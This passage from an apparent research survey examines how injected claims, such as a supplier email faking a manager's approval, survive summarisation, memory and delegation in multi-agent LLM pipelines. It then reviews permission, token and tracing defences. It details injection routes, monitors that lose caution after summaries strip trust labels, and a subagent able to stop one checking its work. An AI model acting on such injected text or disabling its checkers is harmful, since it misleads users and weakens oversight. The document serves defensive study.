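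The comparison changes two things, because the note without the marker also leaves out the planning agent. Hu separated them in a follow-up. When the note attributed the claim to the requester but did not call it unverified, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions, compared with 16% when the note included the word "unverified". A summary that correctly names the supplier as the source of (c) may therefore still fail to make the next component cautious.

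Hu next examined how often ordinary components lose the status. Two AI judges read 60 summaries from five models and found that 10–13% presented the unverified approval as fact. Most of these came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Memory compressors, which shorten a note for storage, did much worse, losing the status entirely in 36% to 90% of their notes, depending on the model.

The study then combined the steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised the note, Qwen2.5-7B compressed it for memory, and one of three monitors made the decision. With the marker intact, the monitors approved between 0% and 5% of risky actions. After the chain processed the note, they approved between 57% and 81%. The marker had made the monitors more cautious in general, not better at judging risk, since with it in view they also rejected between 47% and 100% of the harmless requests. After the chain, they rejected none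 of the harmless requests.

All the open-weight models in these tests are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and one person wrote all 40 risky actions. The first summariser in the chain was also the weakest, so Hu replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B. The wording about verification then survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but approval of risky actions fell by only about ten points, to 43% with one monitor and 48% with another. The better summariser often put the approval in the main clause and the caveat in a separate sentence at the end. A summary of (c) might likewise state that the manager has approved sharing and then add that no confirmation is available. The next component may act on the first sentence and ignore the second, even though the summary contains all the facts.

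A summary can also lose the rule that would have prompted a check. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduces ConPACT, which tests whether compaction preserves users' side constraints, such as an instruction to verify something before acting. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, compaction methods kept only 17% of these constraints on average. If the user had told the calendar assistant to confirm with the manager before sharing anything, a summary could keep the false approval and drop the rule.

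The review suggests that rewriting does more damage than shortening. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them to the context preserved most of them. Replacing old tool results with placeholders also loses information, but it cannot turn a doubtful claim into a fact. On a set of programming tasks, agents solved as many problems when the harness used placeholders as when a model summarised the old results, at lower cost.

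Long-term memory has the same problem. The review reports that in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, a claim lost limits on its use when the system consolidated its memories. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hundreds of papers, similarly concludes that when agents learn from experience, information that was harmless in its original setting can become unsafe if the agent reuses it with more authority or for a wider purpose.

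### Whether several mentions share one origin

Suppose the supplier's claim about the manager's approval also appears in a colleague's follow-up email and in meeting notes. A summariser might report that several sources confirm the approval, although they all repeat the supplier's claim.

*LaunderBench* tests for this error with 100 invented claims. In one scenario, four web pages state that an alloy called Karneth bronze melts at 924°C. All four cite a hobbyist's blog, where the author admits that the figure is a hunch. When asked how well established the figure was, GPT-4o-mini answered that it was "widely documented across multiple sources". Ninety-six of the claims also have a version with independent primary records, which would justify confidence.

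Of the twelve models in the main test, seven, including GPT-4o, presented between 29% and 96% of the weak claims as established. Among the six that did so most often, 79% of the wrong answers explicitly appealed to agreement between sources. GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models made the error in 0–5% of cases. These five also accepted between 79% and 100% of the well-supported claims, so they were not simply refusing to commit themselves.

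A second test shows what these stronger models rely on. It uses the same neutral style for every page and changes only which pages cite which, so that the claim has either one origin or two independent ones. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases with one origin and 93 with two. o3 did so in 12 and 71 cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 0 and 50. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called it established in 68 and 53 of the single-origin cases. They had done well in the main test because they detected the doubt stated at the origin, not because they followed the citations. A summariser that leaves out the word "hunch" would therefore remove the clue they need.

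A small experiment with 30 scenarios supports this. When every page repeated the caveat about the original source, neither GPT-4o-mini nor Haiku labeled any claim as established. When the models saw only copies of the original page that stated the claims confidently, GPT-4o-mini accepted 23 claims and Haiku accepted 5.

Real cases of circular reporting follow this pattern. In one group of ten cases, the researchers used archived pages to trace each claim to an unsourced Wikipedia edit. Every other page in their set appeared after that edit, and in six cases the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had copied from it. Given only the copies, GPT-4o-mini accepted seven of the ten claims and Claude Opus accepted one. Opus recognised some of the hoaxes from its training, so this comparison partly measures memory.

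A correct judgement can be lost in the hand-off, as happened with GPT-4o when the next step saw only its written summaries. Attaching GPT-4o's own label prevented nearly all of these errors. GPT-4o-mini identified the weak source in only 23 of 100 cases, and attaching its label reduced the errors only from 96 to 73.

A better judge, Claude Opus, produced the typed records that eliminated the errors. It read the pages once and recorded whether the claim rested on independent sources. Four cheaper OpenAI models then answered from Opus's summary and this record. OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5-mini did equally well on the weak claims when it served as the judge.

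This success depends on the judge's accuracy. When the researchers used a poor judge that mistook 41 weak origins for independent evidence, the answering models repeated its mistakes in 159 of 164 cases, but made no errors in the 236 cases where its label was right. The tests also involved only one claim per hand-off, and every page showed what it cited. In an inbox, a colleague who repeats the supplier's claim may not say where it came from, so the summariser would first have to work out who had copied whom.

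### Better models or better hand-offs

Flattened roles appear to result from the hand-off, because the models and the attack were the same in all nine agents and the false attributions occurred only where the harness had turned roles into text. The other two losses also involve judgement, so a better model can help. The stronger models in *LaunderBench* rarely mistook repetition for confirmation when they could read the original pages, but the benchmark did not test whether their ordinary summaries would preserve that judgement for another model. When the researchers told Claude Opus to explain in prose how well supported each claim was, the cheaper models again accepted none of the weak claims. But they also did not fully accept 40 of the 384 well-supported claims, because the explanations added unnecessary qualifications.

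Putting a label in structured data does not by itself protect it. Hu put the unverified status into a JSON field, a standard format for structured data, and passed it through one summariser. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the status in 85–88% of cases, compared with 20–25% when the original was prose. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it in every case from prose but in only 10% from the JSON field. In *LaunderBench*, a fixed English sentence worked exactly as well as JSON. Both succeeded there because software delivered the record unchanged, whereas Hu's summarisers could rewrite the field.

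The receiving model also has to respond to the label. Hu told the monitors to accept only approvals that someone had explicitly verified. Two Qwen models then responded correctly to the missing status, but the smallest Qwen model became more vulnerable, and Llama-3.1-8B began to reject many legitimate requests. All the models in *LaunderBench* followed a clear label about sources, perhaps because they only had to word an answer, not decide whether to allow an action.

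Even an ideal model cannot recover what its input no longer contains. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that has to judge a record from text alone. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts a value when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A the probability that it does so when an attacker wrote it. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if the texts are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.2, a system that accepts 95% of legitimate records must also accept at least 75% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates legitimate records perfectly, the system accepts both at the same rate. Better summaries and stronger models can approach this limit but not exceed it.

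As a remedy, Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent and the program that checks its permissions different inputs. The agent still works from the summary, but the checking program receives only the user's messages, which the harness authenticates on arrival and copies unchanged. In 40 attacked test sessions, no action by the attacker succeeded.

This would stop (c) from passing as the user's own words. The calendar assistant still could not determine whether the manager had approved anything, because a genuine approval might also arrive by email. The two emails could have identical text, so the system would have to authenticate the sender and keep that information attached to the claim.

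## What permissions a downstream agent inherits

Even if the calendar assistant accepts the false approval in sentence (c), it can share the calendar only if its credentials and tool settings allow it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, notes that information can influence an agent's decisions without granting it any authority. A developer who cannot keep hostile text out of a chain can therefore still limit what each component can do.

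### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

The standard illustration of misused permission comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about how people used the programming language to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there.

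The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler, rather than the user, had permission to write to that file. The compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It needed the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics, but it could not specify which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved this, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the compiler's code could not list every sensitive file that might be added later. Tymshare then let programs choose between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

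Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would provide another for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct output there, because knowing the file's name would not grant access to it.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". It compares this to a door that opens for the right people without a key. The compiler had this kind of authority over its directory. If programs have to choose a key for each request, they can reserve each key for one purpose, which makes confusion easier to avoid. But a program that tries all its keys until one works can still misuse them.

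### The calendar assistant as a deputy

The calendar assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It can invite people on the user's behalf, which the supplier cannot do. If the summary lists sentence (b) as a task, the assistant may put the outside address into a request made with the user's authority. The calendar service then receives a valid request from the user's own assistant. The address plays the same part here as the name of the billing file did in the compiler's case.

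A language model is harder to protect than a compiler. A programmer can find the two places where the compiler writes a file and assign a different key to each. The assistant reads the user's wishes and the supplier's words in one prompt, and it may lose track of which of them an action serves. It also chooses which function to call, so hostile text can affect that choice as well as the address it uses.

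Capabilities could still help. Suppose the calendar service accepts invitations only through references that the user's software creates, one for each colleague. The outside address in the summary would be plain text, which the assistant could not turn into a reference. The drawback is that the assistant also could not invite a new supplier until the user or another trusted component created a reference for that person.

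Developers can also use attenuation, which means giving each agent in a chain of delegation no more permission than its part of the task needs. If P_k is the set of permissions held by the k-th agent, then every act of delegation must at least satisfy

P_{k+1} ⊆ P_k.

An agent can pass on some or all of its permissions, but never one it lacks. A user with full control of a calendar might let an assistant create events and invite colleagues, but not delete events or invite outsiders. If the assistant asks a helper to find a free slot, the helper only needs to see when people are busy, and no email can give it permission to invite anyone.

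The formula sets an upper limit, but someone still has to decide how much each task needs. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that selects permissions by comparing their meaning with the task, then puts them in macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can restrict further. A holder cannot remove a restriction, because the software calculates each new signature from the previous one. This prevents later agents from widening the permissions, but it cannot correct an initial selection that was too broad.

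Permissions can also last too long. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, discusses granting permissions only when a task requires them and revoking them immediately afterwards. It lists this as an open research question, partly because agents are so useful for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. A user who had to approve the same permissions each morning would lose much of the convenience.

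The brief also discusses a proposed rule that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. In the running example, the summariser and the calendar assistant would each satisfy this rule separately. The summary connects them, so the developer has to apply the rule to the whole chain.

### What a subagent receives from its parent

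In the running example, the developer sets each component's permissions in advance. But some agents create subagents as they work, and the software then has to determine what each subagent receives. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, May 2026) distinguishes three memory modes. The subagent receives everything in its parent's memory (full inheritance), a selection from it (partial inheritance), or nothing.

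Cai and colleagues express the limits on memory and resources as separate rules. Let m(a) be the parent's memory, m(b) the subagent's memory and σ(a,b) the parent's selection. The memory rule is

- m(b) ⊆ m(a) for full inheritance;
- m(b) ⊆ σ(a,b) for partial inheritance;
- m(b) = ∅ for no inheritance.

The resource rule is Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), where ρ(b) is the subagent's role and τ gives the tools and services that role allows. For example, a subagent that searches files should have no access to the calendar, even if its parent does. A system can follow one rule and break the other. The table shows this for a parent that has read sentence (b) and can invite outsiders.

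| Memory | Permissions limited to a role that excludes invitations | All the parent's permissions |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Full | The subagent reads (b) but cannot carry it out | The subagent reads (b) and can carry it out |
| None | The subagent has neither the text nor the permission | The subagent can invite outsiders but has not read (b) |

Anthropic's ordinary subagents start with tools but without the main agent's conversation, so by default they are closest to the bottom right. They are safe from (b) until someone passes it to them or they read the email themselves.

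OpenClaw, the personal agent software that *AgentWorm* also tested, was closest to the top right. When it created a subagent for a continuing conversation, it copied the parent's chat history and tool configuration and added the parent's login profiles as a fallback. By default, it gave subagents every tool except four for managing sessions. In one harmless demonstration, the researchers told the main agent to read a certain file whenever a keyword appeared. A subagent created only to tell jokes about history followed the same rule.

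If every new subagent receives a full copy of the main agent's memory, an injection in that memory reaches all of the main agent's descendants. A subagent created for a single task receives the injection only if the parent includes that part of its memory in the starting prompt. The copies also go out of date. If the main agent later deletes a false approval, existing subagents still have it, and they do not learn when the user withdraws an instruction.

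Cai and colleagues' third rule is that only an agent's direct parent or the main agent may shut it down. OpenClaw broke this rule too, because one subagent could stop another with the same parent. A compromised subagent might therefore disable one that was checking its work.

The researchers repeated the tests with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and the problems appeared with all five. This supports their view that the fault lies mainly in the software around the model. The tests show that the weaknesses exist, but not how often an attack would succeed on an ordinary installation, because the researchers give no success rates and switched on command-line access for the tests.

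Two other open-source systems, Agent Zero and Hermes, create subagents only for specific tasks and start each from a prompt written for its role. This limits how far an injection spreads. But neither system enforces that a subagent's tools match its role, and Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the systems having fewer features, not to deliberate security design. New features could therefore reintroduce the same weaknesses.

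The proposed remedy is a registry that records a subagent's permissions when its parent creates it and checks every later action against that record. Nobody can change the record afterwards, and a parent cannot grant permissions it does not have. Subagents would also check a shared log for information the parent has revoked, so that they don't rely on outdated copies. The experiments demonstrate the attacks, while the argument for these defences rests on the formal model.

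### Testing a permission check against a false approval

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, September 2026) tested a separate permission check in a working chain of four components. A supervisor, ordinary software without a language model, passed each task along in a fixed order. A researcher gathered information, a validator approved or rejected the task, and an executor carried out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records. The researcher and validator used the same 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4.

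Before acting, the executor required a signed, single-use token valid for one task. It also checked a policy that allowed or denied each action based on its type and the resources involved. The policy did not use the documents that the researcher had retrieved, so nothing written in them could change which actions it allowed.

The experiment used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran them with three random seeds. In one attack, a program that approved everything and could sign its own tokens replaced the validator. In the other, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval, much like sentence (c), and the validator read a summary without being told where it came from.

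| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Compromised validator | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised validator | On | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 49% |

The fall from 100% to 0% shows that the executor can block unsafe actions even when the validator has failed completely. The test did not measure how easily an attacker could compromise a validator, because the researchers built the compromise into it.

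Safin and colleagues then tested the two checks separately against the compromised validator, using one seed. The token alone gave no protection, while the policy alone blocked every unsafe action. The token's signature is a code that software calculates from the approval and a secret key. The executor recalculates the code with the same key, and a match shows that someone with the key issued the approval and nobody has altered it. It doesn't show that the action is permitted. The attacker had the key, so the forged approvals passed.

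An attacker can get past a signature without stealing the key. If an uncompromised validator accepted a supplier's email as evidence that the manager had approved sharing the calendar, it would sign a genuine token for a harmful action. Signed tokens still prevent an attacker without the key from forging an approval, transferring it to another task or using it twice. The study did not measure these benefits.

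The result also depends on the quality of the policy. In the main test, the policy copied the labels that the researchers used to mark tasks as safe or unsafe, so it was bound to give the right answers. They repeated the test with a handwritten list of allowed actions that didn't use those labels, and again no unsafe action went through. But the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and the list matched the labels on all 60 tasks. A real organisation would have to write its policy before knowing what its agents will be asked to do.

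The false approval in a document never caused an unsafe action, even with the checks off. The validator treated it as suspicious and rejected every unsafe task, but it also rejected about half of the safe ones. The difference between 59% and 49% reflects variation in the validator's answers (the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure is 28% to 70%), not a benefit of the checks, which can only block actions the validator has approved. A stranger who wrote text like (c) could therefore disrupt a cautious system without getting any action approved.

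The researchers reduced this disruption by asking the same model, in a separate step, to remove claims of prior approval before the validator read the summary. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49% to 7%. The validator also began to approve 4.2% of unsafe tasks, but the executor's checks blocked them all. The fabricated approval was conspicuous because it contained explicit claims about confidence and origin. A subtler one might be harder to remove.

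### What delegation standards record

A developer who controls the whole chain can use a private token format, but agents from different companies need a shared one. Many services use OAuth 2.0, a framework in which an authorisation server issues an access token that an application presents in place of the user's password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth, published the *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* standard in January 2020. It lets a component exchange a token it has received for one suited to the next service.

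The new token can identify the user, the current actor and any earlier actors, and list the permissions granted. Suppose the calendar assistant asks a room-booking agent for help, and that agent contacts the building's reservation service. The final token could name the user, the room-booking agent as the current actor and the calendar assistant as an earlier one. But under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only", and services are not to consider them when deciding whether to allow access.

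Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, identify two other gaps. The receiving service sees only the final permissions, so it cannot verify whether they became narrower or wider at earlier steps. The authorisation server alone writes the list of actors, so there is no independent evidence that an agent agreed to delegate. Their draft adds a signed record for each step and requires that the step's permissions be no wider than those of the previous one. The delegating agent can add its own signature, and the server can pause to ask for the user's consent. The draft covers only simple chains, not cases where several paths lead to the same agent.

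*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a July draft by employees of companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, combines existing standards instead of creating a new token format. The access token names both the user and the agent. A service can exchange it for a short-lived transaction token, which an attacker cannot reuse for another transaction or with different details. The draft also advises against tools forwarding the access tokens they receive, and it prohibits giving credentials to the language model, since an injected instruction could cause the model to reveal them.

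| Proposal or standard | Original user | Delegation path | Narrower permissions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| IETF (finished standard) | Named in the token | Earlier actors listed for information only | Final permissions only |
| Kasselman and colleagues (draft) | Named in the token | Kept in audit records | Transaction tokens limited to one transaction |
| Liu and colleagues (draft) | Traced through the chain | Signed record of each step | Equal or narrower at each step |

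None of this determines which permissions a task needs. Kasselman and colleagues say explicitly that their draft does not cover how to translate a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions. For the calendar assistant, someone still has to decide whether "keep my calendar up to date" includes inviting people from other companies.

Protocols built for AI agents address only part of the problem. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, require the client to specify which server a token is for and the server to check that the token was issued for it. This prevents an agent from using one service's token at another, but does not reveal why the agent made the request. Earlier security guidance for the Model Context Protocol (2025) covered confused deputies among servers that relay requests. In May, tianpan.co's *OAuth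 in MCP* (2026) reported an open request for the protocol to support token exchange on a user's behalf. According to Zhou and Zhang, both this protocol and Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for communication between agents, provide authentication but only broad categories of permission.

Other proposals try to fill the remaining gaps. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose six ways to preserve and validate a delegation path in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The versions in their June draft include options for disclosing all or only part of the path, which matters when a company wants to hide its internal agents from outsiders.

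Some of these documents may never become standards. By September, an IETF working group had adopted the proposal from Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a draft of its own. The draft by Liu and colleagues is an individual submission that expires on 8 December 2026 unless they renew it. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, an earlier draft for asking users to consent to a specific agent, has expired.

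### Permitted actions for bad reasons

Even a complete record of delegation would not expose every attack. Suppose the user lets the calendar assistant share meeting notes with other companies because some projects require it. The assistant reads (c) in a summary, concludes that the manager has approved, and shares the notes with the supplier. Its token correctly names the user and the assistant, the permissions cover sharing, and the policy allows it. The supplier does not appear in the delegation path because it gave the assistant a reason to act but delegated nothing.

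Miller and colleagues make the same point about the compiler, which was allowed to write to the billing file but did so "for the wrong purpose". Attenuation can remove only the permissions that a task does not need, and an attacker can try to misuse the rest. A stricter policy could forbid all sharing with outsiders, but it would also block the assistant when the manager had really approved.

The policy in Safin and colleagues' study evaluated only the proposed action and the resources involved, so a document could not deceive it. But it also could not distinguish a genuine approval from a false one if both led to the same request. Distinguishing them requires knowing where the claim of approval came from and whether anyone checked it. A trust label attached to the claim can carry this information, whereas the assistant's permissions describe only what the assistant may do.

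## Why inherited context is hard to audit

Suppose a user finds an outside address on the guest list for Monday's staff meeting. To explain it, an investigator has to establish which text first contained the suggestion to invite that address, how that text reached the calendar assistant, and whether the assistant would have sent the invitation without it. If the user approved the invitation, the investigator also needs to know what the user saw. The calendar's log records only that the assistant invited the address with the user's credentials, and the entry would look the same if the user had asked for the invitation.

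### What ordinary logs contain

An investigator can use a log of tool calls to establish which arguments an agent submitted and what came back, but the agent's accompanying explanation is evidence only of what the agent wrote. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of forensic work on agent logs, draws this distinction and applies it to citations. If the calendar assistant justifies the invitation by citing "input 3", the investigator needs a record that ties this identifier to a particular email or summary, because even a correct guess is not evidence.

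The records needed to audit inherited context are often missing. According to *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), developers may not foresee which function calls will matter in a new kind of attack, or they switch off complete logging because it adds overhead and privacy risk. Similarly, *SherAgent* (2026) lists missing log data among the main reasons investigations of conventional cyberattacks fail.

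Current standards leave out most of the text by default. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. It records each operation as a span, which holds named fields. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells toolmakers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the developer opts in, because this content is often large and sensitive. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* applies the same rule to agent calls.

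| Operation | Required or recommended fields | Fields the developer must turn on |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Call to a model | Provider, model name, settings, token counts | System instructions, input and output messages |
| Call to a tool | Tool name, call identifier | Arguments and result |
| Call to an agent | Agent name, conversation identifier, model, token counts | System instructions and messages |

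With the default settings, the trace would show that the summariser and the calendar assistant ran, and that the assistant called the invitation function. It would not contain the summary or the invited address.

Turning on the optional fields helps because the format stores each message with its role. But if the developer pasted the summary into a user message, the trace will also record it as a user message, and the investigator can mistake it for the user's own words, just as the model can. The fields for an agent call don't include a trust label. The contents list of OpenTelemetry's later draft adds a span for running a workflow but has none for a hand-off. An investigator therefore has to infer from timing and matching text that one component's output became part of another's prompt.

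These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, and in August 2026 the software vendor TrueFoundry found that they were still in development and had no official release.

### Where the trail breaks

Even with complete logs, an investigator would still have to connect the email to the invitation. Searching earlier text for the outside address works if the summariser copied it. But if the summariser reworded the false approval in sentence (c) as "calendar access cleared", the two versions may share too few words for a text search to match them.

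Sometimes an auditor has no suspicious text to find. For example, the email might lead the summariser to label its sender "internal", which would look normal in any log.

Memory adds a delay between the source and the output. If the summariser saved sentence (b) in its notes, the session that produced the invitation contains only the note. The investigator has to find the session in which the summariser wrote it, which may have been weeks earlier, and the user may have since deleted the email.

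The components may also belong to different companies. An email provider, the summariser's vendor and a calendar service can each keep logs with their own identifiers and retention periods. The investigator may have to rely on a company's record of its own conduct, and without protection against later changes, that record is only as trustworthy as the company holding it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of 71 works, found that the tracing systems it reviewed do not report any such protection.

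Running the model again may not show whether the email caused the invitation, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the assistant acts on the poisoned summary in 60% of runs, a single rerun has a 40% chance of producing no invitation, and an investigator could wrongly clear the email. OpenTelemetry has a field for the random seed, but describes a repeated seed only as making the same result "more likely". The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model.

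Human approval can make the record more misleading. A confirmation window might show the outside address and list today's inbox summary as the source of the request. The user sees the summariser's wording, which may look reasonable, but not the hidden text in the email. If the user approves, the log records that approval, which seems to explain the invitation.

### Use, influence and support

Wang and colleagues classify the links in a trace by the evidence behind them, which offers a way to decide which of these gaps better logging could close. Software can directly record that a component received or produced a text. To show that the text changed a decision, someone usually has to replay the run without it, track the flow of information or use a similar test. An agent's account of its own reasons is weaker evidence, since a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note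 it never mentions.

The calendar assistant runs after the summariser every day, including days when the summary affects nothing, so the order of events is weak evidence that the summary influenced the assistant. Sentence (c) can also cause the assistant to share the calendar without giving it a good reason to, and an audit needs to record both the influence and the lack of justification.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging individual steps and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and an agreed procedure for judging whether evidence supports a claim. Logging every token instead of every step produces a larger record of the same events but no new evidence of influence. Without replay, an investigator can reconstruct what happened but should not state that the email caused the invitation.

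### How NeuroTaint traces a flow

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, April 2026) introduced NeuroTaint, a program that looks for influence in the log of a finished run. It requires the agent's prompts, tool calls, memory operations and written reasoning, as well as a list of which tools count as sources and which as sinks.

NeuroTaint first builds a provenance graph. Each node is a tool call, with its arguments and session, and each connection carries a taint label that identifies the original source. NeuroTaint saves the label with any text the agent writes to memory and restores the label when the agent retrieves that text, even in a later session. In the running example, the graph could connect the email to a note, the note to a later summary and the summary to the invitation. This path would show only that the email could have affected the invitation.

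NeuroTaint then compares the text of each source on the path with the arguments of the sink. It applies up to four tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. It searches for a unique marker that it added to the source text when the agent read it.
2. It measures how much wording the two texts share.
3. It compares their meaning.
4. It divides a long source into short passages and compares each one, so that a hidden sentence does not get lost among pages of harmless text.

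For the comparison of meaning, a small model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The similarity of source s and argument a is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity(s, a) = e(s) · e(a) / (‖e(s)‖ ‖e(a)‖).

A score of 0.60 or more normally counts as a match, but text retrieved from memory needs at least 0.85. This test can match an instruction to a paraphrase that shares few of its words.

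If all four tests fail, NeuroTaint turns to a counterfactual test. Let Π′ be the run that would have taken place with neutral text in place of the source. The source influenced a tool call if

the call is absent from Π′, or its arguments in Π′ are different.

The neutral text might state that a search found no relevant information. A separate language model then reads the original and edited histories and predicts whether the agent would still make the same call, so NeuroTaint does not carry out the run Π′. The model also reports its confidence, which the researchers caution is not a calibrated probability.

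### The test on the supplier's email

Suppose the calendar assistant creates the Tuesday meeting, invites the outside address to the staff meeting and shares the calendar with the supplier. The outside address appears in both the email and the invitation, so comparing their wording would probably find the link. Sharing the calendar is harder to trace, because if the assistant identifies the supplier by a contact number, its call contains nothing from sentence (c). Only the counterfactual test can then reveal the connection.

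The table shows the results an investigator would hope for if each sentence caused exactly one action.

| Text removed from the email | Creates Tuesday meeting | Invites outside address | Shares calendar |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence (a) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence (b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence (c) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The whole email | No | No | No |

Removing the whole email also cancels the Tuesday meeting, which the user wanted. The test detects influence, but the investigator still has to decide whether it was legitimate. Removing one sentence at a time gives a more useful answer.

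In a chained workflow, an investigator who edits the email also has to run the summariser on the edited version and give the new summary to the calendar assistant. The assistant never read the email, and the old summary would still contain the instruction.

The test can fail when sources are duplicated. If a colleague forwarded the supplier's email, either copy might be enough to make the assistant invite the outside address. Removing one copy leaves the other in place, so each appears harmless when tested alone. NeuroTaint removes sources one at a time, which works if the action depends on both sources together but can fail if either would be enough. An investigator would have to remove both copies at once to see their effect.

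Real reruns produce rates, because the assistant's choices vary. Let p₁ be the share of runs in which it sends the invitation with the email present, and p₀ the share without it. Then the proportion of invitations in the first group that depend on the email is at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

With p₁ = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.1, the email was necessary for at least 83% of the invitations. This is strong evidence that Monday's invitation depended on the email, but the assistant might have sent the invitation without it. NeuroTaint's prediction uses far fewer tokens, an average of 457 per query, but it depends on one model correctly predicting another's behaviour.

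### What the benchmark comparison shows

TaintBench, a benchmark built to test NeuroTaint, has 400 scenarios, with 20 in each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. Text from a source is meant to reach or influence a sink in half of the scenarios, though a source and a sink may both appear in the other half too. The comparison baseline is modelled on FIDES, a defence that labels data and blocks forbidden actions.

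They summarise the results with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real flows that the program finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A program gets a high F1 only if its precision and recall are both high. The last column of the table shows the score for a program that flags every scenario.

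| Result | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline | Flag everything |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 | 200 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 | 200 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 | 1.000 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 | 0.667 |

The baseline does worse than flagging everything, so beating it shows little. It treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow. This makes sense for a defence meant to err towards blocking too much, but it is nearly useless for explaining a past action. The baseline raised false alarms in 94 of the 140 main control scenarios, while NeuroTaint raised one. The baseline also flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which suggests it was a poor fit for them. Without those four, its F1 rises to 0.578, still far below NeuroTaint's 0.927.

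The programs performed about equally on two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions regardless of what caused them, so they do not test NeuroTaint's main purpose.

NeuroTaint outperformed the baseline most in the cases that are hardest to trace with ordinary logs. It found 28 of 30 flows that crossed sessions or agents, while the baseline found 5. It also found 37 of 40 flows in which a source changed a decision without any of its text appearing in the action, while the baseline found 17. The gap was smaller when agents reworded the content over several steps, as they would in a chain of summaries. NeuroTaint found 35 of those 42 flows, and the baseline found 31.

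NeuroTaint also wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the action only shared a topic with a source. If the calendar assistant wrote an agenda from the user's notes on a subject that the supplier had also mentioned, NeuroTaint might wrongly trace the agenda to the supplier's email.

Results may be weaker elsewhere because the same researchers designed the program and the benchmark, and the benchmark's categories match the kinds of flow the program looks for. Two of them reviewed every scenario and finalized the labels before the comparison, which reduces the risk of bias. But the labels describe what each scenario was designed to do, and nobody checked them by rerunning the agent without the source.

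Another concern is that the researchers raised the threshold for similar meaning from 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If this term refers to the benchmark's harmless scenarios, the change would suppress false alarms in the cases where they count against NeuroTaint. An investigator with a real log would not know in advance when to apply the stricter threshold.

The agents in the main test used GPT-4.1 mini, an older and inexpensive model. When the agents used Claude Opus 4.6 instead, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Stronger models sometimes refuse to act before they reach the sink, but the scenario is still labeled as a flow, so the lower recall partly reflects attacks that never happened.

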